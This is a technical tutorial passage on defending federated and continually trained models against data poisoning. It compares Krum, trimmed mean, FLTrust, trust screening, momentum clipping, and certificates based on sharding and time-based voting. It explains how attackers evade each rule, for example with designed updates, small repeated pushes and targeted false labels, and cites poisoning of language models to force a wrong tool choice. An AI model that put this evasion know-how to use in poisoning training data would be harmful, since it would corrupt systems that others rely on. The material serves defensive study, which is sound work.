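Krum measures each update's distance only to its nearest neighbours because two attackers could otherwise work together to get a bad update chosen. If the server chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, one attacker could send −50 to drag the average of all six updates far from the honest ones, and the other could send that average, −9.18. The server would choose the second attacker's update because the average always has the smallest total. Krum's guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 updates, where f is the number of attackers, so it needs at least seven when there are two attackers.

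Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate the other two rules are when all honest devices draw their data from the same distribution. If n devices have m records each and a share ε of the devices is dishonest, the trimmed mean's error shrinks in proportion to

ε/√m + 1/√(nm)

leaving out constants and logarithms. For losses shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, no method can do much better. The median has an extra term, 1/m. With 100 vehicles, 50 photos each and one dishonest firm in ten, the two main terms are 0.014 each and the extra one is 0.02. The trimmed mean is therefore the better choice when each device has few records.

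Both rules have a weakness in large models because an attacker can change every parameter slightly, so that each value looks normal but the combined change is large. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that, under weaker assumptions about the data, the error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of parameters (a factor of about 23 for 513 parameters), while the best known methods avoid this growth.

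Krum also uses only one vehicle's update and throws away the other 99, so the result is about as noisy as a single vehicle's data. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the best-scoring updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) shows that a small change to the scoring lets Multi-Krum tolerate any dishonest minority. Krum's original guarantee also requires honest updates to be very precise. If ten of the 100 vehicles are dishonest, the true gradient must be at least 21 times as long as the typical random error in one vehicle's gradient. This condition eventually fails because the true gradient shrinks towards zero as training nears its end.

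### FLTrust: compare each update with a trusted one

All three rules depend on an honest majority, and an attacker who knows the rule can design updates to beat it. In tests by Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, an attack of this kind raised the error rate of a model that used Krum from 10% to 90% on handwritten digits. Their own method gives the server a small reference set, which can have fewer than 100 records. In each round, the server does the following:

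1. It trains the current model on the reference set, as a vehicle would, to get its own update, g₀.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between g₀ and each incoming update. This is 1 if both point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
3. It sets negative similarities to zero. The results are the trust scores.
4. It stretches or shrinks every update to the length of g₀, then averages them with the trust scores as weights.

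Suppose three vehicles have similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5. Their scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 1.2, so their weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If g₀ has a length of 2, the combined update moves the model 0.75 × 0.9 × 2 + 0.25 × 0.3 × 2 = 1.5 in the direction of g₀. If the three updates originally had lengths of 1, 2 and 100, a plain average would have moved the model about 16 in the opposite direction, almost entirely because of the third vehicle.

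The server's own update affects only the scores and lengths. Cao and colleagues left it out of the average because a small reference set may not represent everyone's data, and its update would always have had full trust. On digits spread evenly over the devices, FLTrust kept the error rate at 4%, the same as FedAvg with no attack, even when 60% of the devices colluded in an attack designed against FLTrust. As with Konstantinov and Lampert's weights for data sources, the verified data lets the method withstand a dishonest majority.

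The score can miss harmful changes, however. An update with a similarity of 0.9 can still have a component perpendicular to g₀ that is 44% as long as the whole update. If the reference set contains no photos of one firm's repair patches, a change that affects only those patches may lie almost entirely in that component. Ten of the 100 vehicles could then keep nearly full trust while pushing the model by about 4% of the length of g₀ in every round. The authority should therefore make sure the reference set includes verified photos of every surface that somebody could profit from mislabelling.

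### When honest vehicles differ

Suppose two of ten reporting vehicles work in the district with brick streets. For a parameter that responds to brick, those two send 1.0, and the other eight, which never see brick, send 0. The average is 0.2, so the model learns something about brick. The median, the trimmed mean with k = 2 and Krum all give 0, so it learns nothing about brick. Two vehicles that falsely label their firm's patches "sound" could send the same pattern of numbers, so a rule that uses only these updates cannot both protect the residents of the brick streets and stop the firm.

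The mathematics shows the same trade-off. For its version of Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that the squared error of the result is at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own average, where

κ = 6 × (1 + f/(n − 2f))

If ten of 100 vehicles are dishonest, κ is 6.75. The error is zero if all the honest vehicles agree, and the guarantee weakens as they differ more.

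The paper's remedy is to replace each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself, before applying a robust rule. In the five-vehicle example, each honest update becomes 1.03 and the false one becomes −1.58, so the median is 1.03, the same as the honest average. In the brick example, the result is still 0 if the authority expects two attackers (f = 2) but rises to 0.11 if it expects one (f = 1). So an operator who prepares for more attackers than there are loses more of the information that honest minorities could contribute to the model.

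#### When a plain average does better

A contractor who can only falsify labels has far less influence on the model than one who can send any numbers. In the road classifier, changing a label changes the term (p − y) by exactly 1, so a false label can't produce an update of unlimited size.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, examined this case in networks without a server, where each device exchanges models with its neighbours. They write δ for the share of poisoned devices in the whole network, δ_max for the largest share among any honest device's neighbours, and ξ for how far honest gradients can differ from their average. If the data differs strongly between devices, a measure of the remaining error is proportional to

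- δ² × ξ² for a weighted mean
- δ_max² × ξ² for the best robust rules of one common type

In one of their networks, one device in ten was poisoned, but it supplied a third of the models that some honest devices combined. The second expression is then 11 times the first. The weighted mean can also do better when the poisoned device cuts the honest ones off from one another, or when honest devices have few connections and many poisoned neighbours.

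In one study, ten devices, one of which had flipped labels, trained on digits and photographs. When all devices had similar data, robust rules matched or beat the weighted mean. When each device had different classes, the weighted mean ranked among the best rules in one network and first in the other two, where several robust rules lost much of their accuracy.

If a server receives updates from every device, the two shares are equal, so a lower overall share gives no advantage. The result also covers only general accuracy, not targeted attacks. A firm that supplies most of the labels for its own patches would dominate the average for those patches too.

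The choice of rule therefore depends partly on who controls the vehicle's software. If secure hardware proves that the vehicle ran the authority's program, the contractor can falsify only the data, and the authority can reasonably average the updates with a limit on each one's length. If the contractor can change the program, the authority needs a robust rule or a trusted comparison.

#### A reference set for each group

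FLTrust can also give low scores to honest updates from a minority of devices, such as those on brick streets when the reference set shows mostly asphalt. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) divides the devices into groups with similar data and gives each group its own reference set. It runs FLTrust within each group and then combines the groups' results, in the simplest version with FedAvg. *Fixing by Mixing* had addressed robustness for devices with differing data three years earlier, though Rassou and Gonzalez believe their method is the first to do so.

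The table shows accuracy in per cent on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 devices in ten groups and 20% of the devices dishonest.

| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust with FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 54.0 |
| Flipped labels | 52.8 | 50.0 |
| Designed against Krum | 32.1 | 48.4 |
| Designed against trimmed mean | 32.6 | 51.7 |

The new method made its large gains against attacks on the updates themselves. It did slightly worse against flipped labels, the easiest attack for the contractor. Rassou and Gonzalez suggest that ten devices per group leave less room for error than 100 together. They also made the devices within each group similar to one another, which favours their method.

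Results were less encouraging on real wildlife photos from three African regions, where plain FedAvg was the most accurate method with no attack and under both attacks tested. Weather, daylight and camera position varied a lot within each region, so even a regional reference set may have been unrepresentative. Under the attack designed for the trimmed mean, though, FoggyTrust's accuracy fell only from 65% to 60%, while FLTrust's fell from 64% to 43%.

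The extra reference sets require a lot of labeling. When Rassou and Gonzalez split 100 verified digits among ten groups instead of giving each group 100, accuracy without an attack fell from 96% to 79%. The authority's inspectors would need five weeks to label 100 photos for each of ten districts.

### Reduce an update's weight or reject it

The server can give a suspicious update less weight or leave it out altogether. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, compared the two. Their server applies each update to the current model by itself, measures the change in accuracy on 1,000 verified images, and compares that change with those of the other updates in the round:

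score = (change − median change) / (1.48 × median distance from the median change)

Suppose five updates change accuracy by +1, 0, −1, −2 and −12 points. The median is −1, and the median distance from it is 1. The −2 update scores −0.7 and the −12 update scores −7.4. The server rejects anything that scores below −3.5, so it rejects only the −12 update. Rejecting every update that lowers accuracy would have excluded three of the five, even though an update from an honest vehicle that drives on unusual roads can easily lower accuracy when the server tests it alone.

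A trust score combines this result with the update's direction and length, the device's earlier results and how often it took part. The experiments used handwritten digits and 50 devices, ten of which took part in each round. A fifth of the devices labelled every digit as the next one. The table shows final accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Moderate differences between devices | Severe differences |
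|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 72.8 | 79.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5 | 89.4 |
| Trust weighting | 98.4 | 96.4 |
| Trust weighting, screening and trimming | 98.4 | 95.3 |

Trust weighting accepted every dishonest update and still produced an accurate model, because it gave those updates very little weight. Screening rejected 96% of dishonest updates and 10% of honest ones when differences were moderate, and 89% of dishonest updates and 23% of honest ones when differences were severe. Since honest devices were four times as common, about half of all rejected updates in the severe case came from honest devices. Shrestha and Joshi didn't identify these honest devices, which may have been mainly the ones with the most unusual data.

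The trimmed mean was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it removed only the highest and lowest of ten values, although on average two of the ten devices were dishonest. FedAvg's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points in the moderate case. The attack was simple and did not adapt to the defence, so the study is better evidence about the harm from rejecting honest updates than about security.

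Weighting is the better default for the road authority. The authority can use the screening result to decide which vehicles the inspectors should check. Rejection makes more sense if contractors are paid for each accepted update. The authority should leave out the part of the trust score that rewards frequent participation, because it penalises vehicles that get stuck in snow.

### Small pushes in every round

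An attacker can stay within the normal spread of honest updates and push in the same direction every time. Suppose honest updates to one parameter average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. A dishonest vehicle that always sends −0.9 looks ordinary in any single round, since about one honest update in six is at least as low. If ten of 100 vehicles do this, they pull the average from 0.1 to 0, and the model stops learning that parameter.

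Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, showed that rules that use only the current round can fail against such attacks, however long training lasts. In their method, each device sends a running average of its gradients, known as momentum:

new momentum = 0.9 × old momentum + 0.1 × latest gradient

Random errors partly cancel out over the rounds, so the standard deviation of honest vehicles falls from 1 to 0.23. The dishonest vehicle's average stays at −0.9, so it goes from one standard deviation below the honest average to more than four below.

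The server then uses centred clipping. It starts from the previous round's result, limits how far each new update can differ from it, and adds the average of the limited differences. If the previous result was 1.0 and the limit is 0.5, the five updates from the first example differ from it by −10.1, −0.3, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The server changes −10.1 to −0.5, so the average difference is −0.08 and the new result is 0.92. No vehicle can move the result by more than 0.1 in one round.

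Averaging each vehicle's updates over time makes any lasting difference easier to see, whether or not an attacker caused it. The vehicles from the brick streets also send unusual updates week after week, so they stand out as clearly as an attacker does. Inspectors still have to find out which unusual updates come from attackers.

Another approach is to store a trust score for each device instead of its gradients. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) multiplies each device's score after every round by a factor that falls with signs of abnormality and rises with useful contributions. A learning program decides when to raise or lower the scores. Combining evidence over many rounds helps only if each round provides some. In tests with ten devices, a backdoor still worked 41% of the time, and the system scored 0.53 at ranking dishonest devices below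 honest ones, where 0.5 is guessing.

### Late and missing updates

The rules above assume that every device reports in every round. Blanchard and colleagues' server treats a missing update as zero. With that approach, if two of five vehicles send 1.0 and 1.1 and the other three send nothing, the median is 0 and the model does not change.

Leaving out the missing vehicles creates a different problem, because it can increase one firm's share of the updates. A firm with ten of the 100 vehicles controls 10% of the updates when all of them report. If only 25 report, including all ten of the firm's, it controls 40%. If only 20 report, again including those ten, it controls half, and the median, trimmed mean and Krum no longer protect against it. The authority can prevent this by first averaging the updates from each firm and then applying a robust rule to the ten firms' averages. A dishonest firm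 then counts once, however many of its vehicles report. To use Krum against one dishonest firm, the authority would have to wait for at least five firms to report.

A late update can harm the model even if the device calculated it correctly. Suppose the best value of a parameter is 1, and its value in version 10 of the model is 0. A vehicle with that version calculates a change of +0.5 and then loses its connection. By the time it reports, the other vehicles have brought the parameter to 0.9 in version 13. Adding 0.5 gives 1.4, which is further from 1 than 0.9 was. An update like this is called a stale gradient because the device calculated it for parameters the model no longer has. A common correction divides the change by one plus the number of versions missed. The vehicle missed three versions, so its change shrinks to 0.125 and the parameter becomes 1.025.

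Asynchronous methods apply each update when it arrives, which suits devices that can't repeat their training on the newest version of the model. Because the server handles only one update at a time, it can't take a median and has to compare the update with something else.

Kardam, which Damaskinos and colleagues introduced in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning* (2018), looks at how a device's gradient changes as the model changes:

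rate = size of the change in the device's gradient / size of the change in the model's parameters

The server rejects an update if this rate is unusually high compared with other devices' rates. It also limits how many recent updates can come from the same device and gives stale updates less weight. The method assumes that fewer than a third of the devices are dishonest.

This filter should catch erratic numbers, but it misses false labels. When the road classifier changes, p is the only part of a photo's gradient that changes, so the difference between the old and new gradients is the same whether the label y is true or false. A contractor that keeps its false labels consistent would have the same rate as an honest one.

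In Zeno++ (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019), the server estimates how much each update would reduce the loss on a small, verified reference set, subtracts a penalty for the update's length, and accepts the update if the result is high enough. Zeno++ doesn't need a majority of devices to be honest. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues, 2026) adapts a rule from a variant called ZenoPS, which rejects an update that points clearly against the trusted one and shortens any that is longer. In the example above, the trusted update for version 13 would be +0.05. The stale +0.5 points the same way, so the server would accept it but shorten it to 0.05, and the parameter would go to 0.95. The limit on length therefore protects against both attackers and delays. But these methods have the same weakness as FLTrust, because they can still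 accept a change that affects only surfaces missing from the reference set.

### Learning without a server

In gossip learning, devices send their models directly to randomly chosen others whenever they are online, so nobody has to wait for a round to finish. Gregoriadis and colleagues used this for search engines that learn from clicks. In their system, RankGuard, each user's computer tests an incoming model on that user's own past searches. It measures how much better the new model predicts the clicks than the current one, after allowing for the fact that people tend to click whatever is at the top. It then calculates

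t = √(number of searches) × average improvement / standard deviation of the improvements

α = 1/(1 + e^−4t)

new model = (1 − α) × current model + α × incoming model

Suppose an incoming model is slightly worse, by an average of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 100 searches, t is −1 and α is 0.02, so the computer takes almost nothing from the incoming model. After four searches, t is −0.2 and α is 0.31, so the incoming model makes up nearly a third of the updated one. New users therefore have the least protection. In a separate test with a minimally altered model, RankGuard needed about 40 searches to reject it reliably.

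The main experiments simulated 100 computers, 20 of them dishonest, over 30,000 searches. The table shows ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, on one of four datasets, with users who clicked every relevant result. Computers that never exchanged models scored 0.326, and those given the identities of the dishonest ones scored 0.415.

| Defence | Reversed clicks | Small shifts within the normal spread | Reversed updates |
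|---|---|---|---|
| RankGuard | 0.404 | 0.391 | 0.392 |
| FLTrust's rule | 0.403 | 0.400 | 0.317 |
| ZenoPS's rule | 0.374 | 0.379 | 0.308 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.228 |
| None | 0.089 | 0.245 | 0.219 |

Against small shifts, the trimmed mean did worse than no defence, and in two of the three attacks its users would have been better off learning alone. RankGuard came first in most settings across the four datasets, but it did poorly on one dataset when users clicked on many irrelevant results, scoring about 0.30 under the reversed-click attack, compared with about 0.42 for the trimmed mean. RankGuard took 0.13 seconds to check a model against 1,000 searches, while the other methods that use past searches took about 8 seconds.

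An attacker who knew a user's search history could design models that passed the test, and RankGuard then did worse than learning alone. Testing each model on a random fifth of the history largely solved this, but only after a user had made roughly 80 to 150 searches.

Every computer in the simulation ran one search per round, so no model arrived weeks late, and the results provide little evidence about devices that are offline for long periods. The method also relies on users wanting good results for themselves, which makes their own clicks a trustworthy reference. A contractor who wants the model to classify its patches as sound doesn't have that incentive. If the vehicles exchanged models directly, one with falsified labels would keep the models that agreed with those labels and pass them on.

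## Calculate how far an attacker could move the model

Some poisoned records will get past every check, so the authority needs to know how much harm they could do. A certificate is a proven upper limit on the damage from any attack within stated assumptions. As long as those assumptions hold, it covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a test covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

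### The limit for a running average

The easiest model to analyse is the running average that showed earlier how poison fades, written here with θ for the current estimate, z for the newest record and η for the learning rate:

θ ← (1 − η)θ + ηz

The authority could use this rule to track the share of damaged roads, with z = 1 for a "damaged" label and z = 0 for a "sound" one.

Suppose each new record comes from the attacker with probability ε, and no false record lies further than R from the true mean. Honest records equal the true mean on average. If e is the expected error before an update, then

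new e ≤ (1 − η)e + ηεR

The first term is what remains of the old error, and the second is the largest push the attacker can add. Once e reaches εR, the right-hand side is also εR, so the error can't grow any further. If the estimate starts out correct, then after t records

e ≤ εR × (1 − (1 − η)^t)

An attacker who always sends the most extreme allowed record reaches this limit in the long run. Watching the model doesn't help the attacker exceed it, because no record can add more than R.

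The learning rate affects how quickly the expected shift approaches εR but doesn't change that limit. The shift reaches 90% of εR after 22 records with η = 0.1 and after about 230 with η = 0.01. A high rate also makes the estimate fluctuate more, so the error on a given day can exceed εR even though the expected error doesn't.

The limit holds only if the attacker's share is ε at every step. If a contractor uploads 500 false records in one evening and the program processes them in a row, the contractor's share is 100% for that run. With η = 0.01, the average moves 99% of the way to the false value. If the authority shuffles the week's records first, the contractor's share is 0.9% throughout.

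### Caps on influence

If an attacker controls 1,000 of the week's 55,200 records, ε is 0.018. If 10% of roads are damaged, a false "damaged" label is 0.9 from the mean, so the attacker can raise the estimate by at most 0.018 × 0.9, or 1.6 percentage points. A false "sound" label is only 0.1 from the mean, so it can lower the estimate by at most 0.2 points.

If the authority limits the public app to a tenth of the total weight, ε falls to 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, because the attacker has 2% of the app's 50,000 records. The cap helps even more if the attacker sends 50,000 false records on top of the 49,000 honest ones, when ε rises to 0.48 without the cap but only to 0.05 with it.

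But the weight taken from the app has to go to other sources, and an attacker who captures one of those can then do more harm. The discrepancy formula gave the contractors a weight of 0.78 because their labels resembled the inspectors'. If an attacker captures the contractors' whole feed, for example by breaking into a depot server that all ten firms use, ε is 0.78. The table compares the formula's weights with equal weight for every label and with a capped scheme that gives the inspectors 0.40, the contractors 0.50 and the app 0.10.

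| What the attacker controls | ε, every label equal | ε, formula's weights | ε, capped weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 app records | 0.018 | 0 | 0.002 |
| The whole app | 0.906 | 0 | 0.10 |
| One of ten contracting firms | 0.009 | 0.078 | 0.05 |
| All the contractors' data | 0.091 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| One of eight inspectors | 0.0005 | 0.028 | 0.05 |

A trust weight reflects how useful an honest source is, but ε depends on what happens if the source stops being honest. With the capped weights, one inspector's 25 weekly labels count as much as 25,000 app labels, so the authority should protect an inspector's login far more carefully than an app account. It should also apply caps to anything a single attacker could capture, such as a firm, a shared server or a supplier of camera software.

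Caps also make the model less precise. The chance term in the discrepancy formula rises from 0.019 to 0.029 because the capped scheme relies more heavily on just 200 inspector labels.

None of these figures applies to photos of one firm's own patches, where the firm supplies 500 of the 600 labels and its ε is 0.83. With the capped weights, an inspector's label counts 20 times as much as a contractor's, so if inspectors supplied 25 of the other 100 labels, the firm's ε would fall to 0.47.

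### When the filter moves with the attacker

In the εR limit, R is measured from the true mean, which is not available to any filter. A filter normally measures distance from its current estimate, which the attacker may be moving.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates the limits on how far an attacker can move a detector that stores the centre of the normal records. The detector raises an alarm for any record more than one radius from the centre and adds the records it accepts to the average. The attacker wants it to accept a harmful record outside this circle. The best strategy is to keep sending records at the point on the circle's edge nearest the harmful record, so that the centre and the edge move towards it.

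If the attacker controls all incoming data, the result depends on how much the detector remembers. Let n be the number of records it starts with and i the number of attack records:

- If it remembers everything, the centre moves at most ln(1 + i/n) radii.
- If it always averages over n records, the centre moves i/n radii.

With n = 1,000, moving the centre three radii takes about 19,000 attack records in the first case and 3,000 in the second. But a detector that keeps all its past data also adapts slowly to real changes.

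The limits are much stronger when honest data keeps arriving. If the attacker supplies a share ε of the records, the average push is ε radii per n records, and the honest records pull the centre back by (1 − ε) times its displacement. The two balance at

displacement = ε/(1 − ε)

When ε is small, this is almost the same as εR. At ε = 0.018 it is 0.0183 radii. At ε = 0.78 it is 3.5 radii rather than the 0.78 it would be if R were fixed, because each false record can lie further out than the one before.

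This formula assumes that the detector accepts every honest record, even after its centre has moved. In practice it would start rejecting some of them, which weakens the pull back to the truth. Kloft and Laskov therefore add an alarm. If the detector rejects more than a share α of honest records, the operator restores a safe version and stops the updates. The limit becomes

(ε + α(1 − ε)) / ((1 − ε)(1 − α))

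With ε = 0.15 and α = 0.005, this is 0.182 radii, only slightly above the 0.176 from the simpler formula. But the operator needs a reliable set of honest records to measure α.

#### The estimate of 5 to 20 percent

Kloft and Laskov applied these limits to 2,950 harmless web requests recorded at a German research institute and 20 types of attack on web servers. They calculated the centre from 1,000 harmless requests and set the radius so that the detector would reject one harmless request in a thousand. The attacks lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the circle. Solving the formula for ε shows that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov describe this range as 5 to 20 percent.

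They simulated one of these attacks, for which the formula gave a critical share of 15.2%. The attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, so the calculated share was close to the true threshold in this case.

These percentages apply to one detector and one collection of traffic. An attack closer to the circle would need a smaller share. The percentages also assume that the centre of the honest data does not move, but the authority updates its model because the roads change.

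### A certificate for attackers who watch the model

A classifier is harder to analyse than an average because a record's effect depends on the current parameters. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) proposed a general method for certifying models against adaptive attackers. At every step, the attacker sees the model's whole history and chooses any record from an allowed set. With probability ε, the model trains on that record instead of an honest one. Bose and colleagues believe this is the first general framework for such attackers, since earlier certificates dealt with poison added to a dataset before training.

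#### How the proof works

The proof is a form of bookkeeping. It gives every possible state of the model a number, λ(θ), which represents harm stored up for later. Suppose that for every state and every allowed record,

harm now + expected λ after the update − λ before it ≤ B

Summing this inequality over many steps cancels every λ term except the first and last, and their effect on the average shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. The long-run average harm therefore can't exceed B, whatever strategy the attacker follows. The operator needs to check the inequality for only a single step, but must do so for every state the model could be in.

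The running average makes a good test. Measure θ from the true mean, count θ itself as the harm, and choose λ(θ) = θ/η. If the attacker's record is a, the left-hand side is

θ + ((1 − η)θ + ηεa)/η − θ/η = εa

This is at most εR, the same limit as before, and the learning rate has cancelled out.

This duality argument replaces the problem of finding the attacker's most harmful strategy with the dual problem of finding the λ that gives the lowest B. Any λ gives a valid limit, and under some further conditions the best one gives the exact worst case. Bose and colleagues search only among quadratic functions, so their limit may be higher than necessary.

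#### What the experiments covered

Bose and colleagues worked out the calculation for estimating a mean and for training a two-class linear classifier, and they outlined an extension to more classes. The classifier's inputs have a limited length, and a penalty keeps its parameters from growing too large.

The certificate requires the distribution of honest data, which an operator doesn't know in advance, so the researchers chose the learning rate and the penalty using similar problems. For example, they chose the settings on pairs of handwritten digits such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8, then tested them on 1 and 7. They also used pictures of clothing, small photographs and ratings of chatbot answers.

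With ε between 1% and 5%, three kinds of attack on the pictures always caused less loss than the certified limit, as they must if the certificate is valid. The most loss an ideal attacker could cause lies somewhere between the losses from these attacks and the limit, but the result doesn't show how close it is to the limit.

The results for estimating a mean are more puzzling. Bose and colleagues report much smaller errors with the defence, which adds random noise to every update, than without it. But independent noise can't reduce an attacker's average pull on a running average, and it adds errors of its own. More noise can also only raise the limit in their formula. Somebody should repeat this experiment before an operator relies on the defence.

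The road authority's last layer is a linear classifier, so the method could in principle apply to it. The authority would have to change its loss function, update in steps instead of retraining from a log, and assume that honest data stays the same. The formula allows any target, so the authority could calculate a certificate for chosen photos, such as one firm's patches, but the picture experiments measured harm only on ordinary data. There seems to be no published extension to deep networks yet.

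### Split the data and take a vote

Another kind of certificate requires no analysis of the training method. The operator divides the data into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and uses the answer that gets the most votes. Levine and Feizi introduced this approach for deep networks in 2020 as Deep Partition Aggregation.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, give the standard rule. A false record affects only one shard, and the proof assumes the worst, that it gives the attacker complete control of that shard's vote. If the leading answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂, then k false records can't change the result as long as

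V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

Suppose 80 of 100 models call a road damaged and 20 call it sound. The gap is 60 votes, so any 29 records could be false without changing the answer, but 30 could produce a tie.

This is practical for the road authority because its image network is frozen. A hundred last layers have only 51,300 parameters in total, and each photo trains just one of the layers, so training them all takes about as long as training a single layer.

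The certificate's protection depends on how the authority assigns photos to shards. If it spreads one firm's 500 photos at random, they will reach nearly all 100 shards, and the certificate will be useless against that firm. If it puts all of a firm's photos in one shard, the firm controls at most one vote. The app group's 500 accounts could still reach nearly every shard, so the authority should reserve, say, ten shards for the app. Even if all ten votes are false, an 80 to 20 result can fall only to 70 to 30.

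The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Few other firms have photographed the dishonest firm's patches, so the other models may get those patches wrong even without an attack.

#### The cost of small shards

Each model sees only a fraction of the data, which can sharply reduce accuracy. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which studies models that classify linked items, reports that splitting one dataset's labels into 100 parts reduced accuracy to just over 20%, even without an attack. The paper's method, which also learns from unlabelled items, generally restored accuracy to between 70% and 80%. When the attacker could change both labels and links, the data could be split into only about ten parts, and there was hardly any guarantee against even one change.

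A system can use fewer shards if its guarantee doesn't assume that one false record controls a whole model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many false labels each model can withstand. For example, if changing each vote takes five false labels, changing 30 votes takes 150. With models that resist false labels well, a few large shards gave stronger guarantees than many small ones. The calculation is exact only for sufficiently wide neural networks and covers only changed labels. Certificates of this kind have yet to be developed for networks of ordinary width.

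#### Votes between language models

Ghitu and Wicker applied voting to language models with one to four billion parameters. They distinguish an attack that changes an answer in any way from one that produces a particular harmful answer, which can be much harder. Suppose answers A, B and C have 60, 40 and 0 votes. Changing ten votes from A to B produces a tie. To make C win, the attacker has to change 34 votes, because C must overtake both A and B.

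In the largest test, 500 copies of a small model each trained on 100 examples of choosing software tools. For the median test question, an attacker would have needed at least 249 false records, about 0.5% of the 50,000 examples, to make the models choose a particular wrong tool. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before this training. Running all the copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

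Longer answers are harder to protect because a change to one word can alter everything after it. When users' preferences between answers were split into 20 shards, the standard rule guaranteed an average of about six tokens (words or parts of words) against one false record, and less than one token against nine false records.

Voting can still help when the certificate doesn't apply. In a separate test, false records made up 10% of the data, enough to reach every shard. In the worst case for a single model, the attack worked 49% of the time, but only 6% of the time against the vote. Ghitu and Wicker leave backdoors with a trigger as an open problem, which *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) addresses.

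### Limit attacks by time

An attacker who can open any number of accounts will exceed any limit on the number of records. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit time instead, and define two measures:

- Earliness is the time from the first poisoned record to the end of data collection.
- Duration is the time from the first poisoned record to the last.

Earliness and duration both include the first and last periods. Suppose a group sends false labels from week 41 through week 44, and the authority collects data through week 52. The attack's earliness is 12 weeks and its duration is four weeks.

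Their method, temporal aggregation, works as follows:

1. At the end of each period, train a new model on the data from the last n periods.
2. Keep the latest k models.
3. Use the answer that gets the most votes from them.

An attack with an earliness of τ can affect only the latest τ models. The answer is safe if the remaining models give it a lead of at least τ votes, or one more if a tie would go to the other answer. An attack with a duration of τ can affect at most τ + n − 1 models in a row, because each poisoned period can enter n models. The program tries every possible starting point for the attack and checks whether the answer would stay the same.

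Suppose the authority trains one model on each week's data and keeps 24 models. If all 24 call a road damaged, the attacker could control everything that arrived in the last 11 weeks and still lose the vote by 13 to 11. If each model used three weeks of data, an attack that stopped before the release could last at most nine weeks with the same guarantee. In either case, the guarantee holds however many false records the attacker adds during those weeks.

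#### Results on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 71 months, which the models had to sort into 41 categories. They tested on each month from the 37th onwards, using models trained on earlier months. Using 24 models, each trained on one month of data, they could certify a sizeable share of correct answers against attacks that had begun as much as 8 to 11 months earlier, or had lasted as long as 6 to 9 months. Low accuracy held that share down, since even without an attack a single model trained on the latest month got only 54% of the headlines right.

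Older data improved accuracy on some subjects and reduced it on others. When a single model trained on the last twelve months of data instead of just the last month, its accuracy rose from 52% to 62% on travel but fell from 59% to 26% on world news.

The same delay applies to real changes. If the authority tightens its definition of damage in June, a vote among 24 weekly models might not follow the new definition until the 13th week. The authority can discard the old models at once when it makes the change itself, but if the roads change, it would first need confirmation from its inspectors.

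The method also relies on dates that the attacker can't set. A contractor who brings in three weeks of photos could claim that some false ones are even older. The authority should therefore use the date of arrival to decide which model trains on a photo, unless secure hardware in the camera signs the time. A contractor who lies throughout a contract will still eventually affect every model in the vote.

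### What each certificate assumes

| Certificate | What it limits | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| εR for a running average | Expected shift of the average | The attacker's share is ε at every step, false records lie within R of the true mean, and that mean stays the same |
| Kloft and Laskov's | Expected shift of a detector's centre | The attacker's share is known, the honest centre stays the same, and the operator can measure false alarms |
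| Bose and colleagues' | Average harm in the long run | The model is a mean or a linear classifier, ε is fixed, and the operator knows the distribution of honest data |
| Partition and vote | Whether a number of false records can change an answer | Each record affects only one separately trained model |
| Temporal aggregation | Whether an attack of a given earliness or duration can change an answer | The attacker can't backdate records, and each model uses data only from its own periods |

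None of these covers a large model that an operator updates continually in the usual way. Bose and colleagues' method must check every state the model could reach. For a linear classifier, they can turn this into a problem that standard software solves. Nobody has shown how to do this for a network with billions of parameters, where one record can affect all later answers in complicated ways.

Voting works with any kind of model, but it requires the models to remain separate. In ordinary continual training, each version starts from the one before, so a false record from January can affect every later version. An operator could keep 100 separate models and update each from its own shard, but this means storing and running 100 large models. The false records would also add up over the years, and a vote that can withstand 29 of them offers no guarantee once 30 have reached different shards.

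Temporal aggregation avoids this build-up by dropping old models, but each new model must start from a version that was not trained on the incoming data. If it starts from last week's model, it inherits the effects of last week's poisoned data. The shared starting point must also be clean, which is hard to guarantee for a language model trained on text collected from across the web.

Filters and trust scores can also break the separation between shards. If the authority calculates a filter from all the week's records, a false record in one shard can change which records the filter admits to the others. The fixed filter recommended earlier, built only from verified labels, avoids this.

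## Update a language model from its users' feedback

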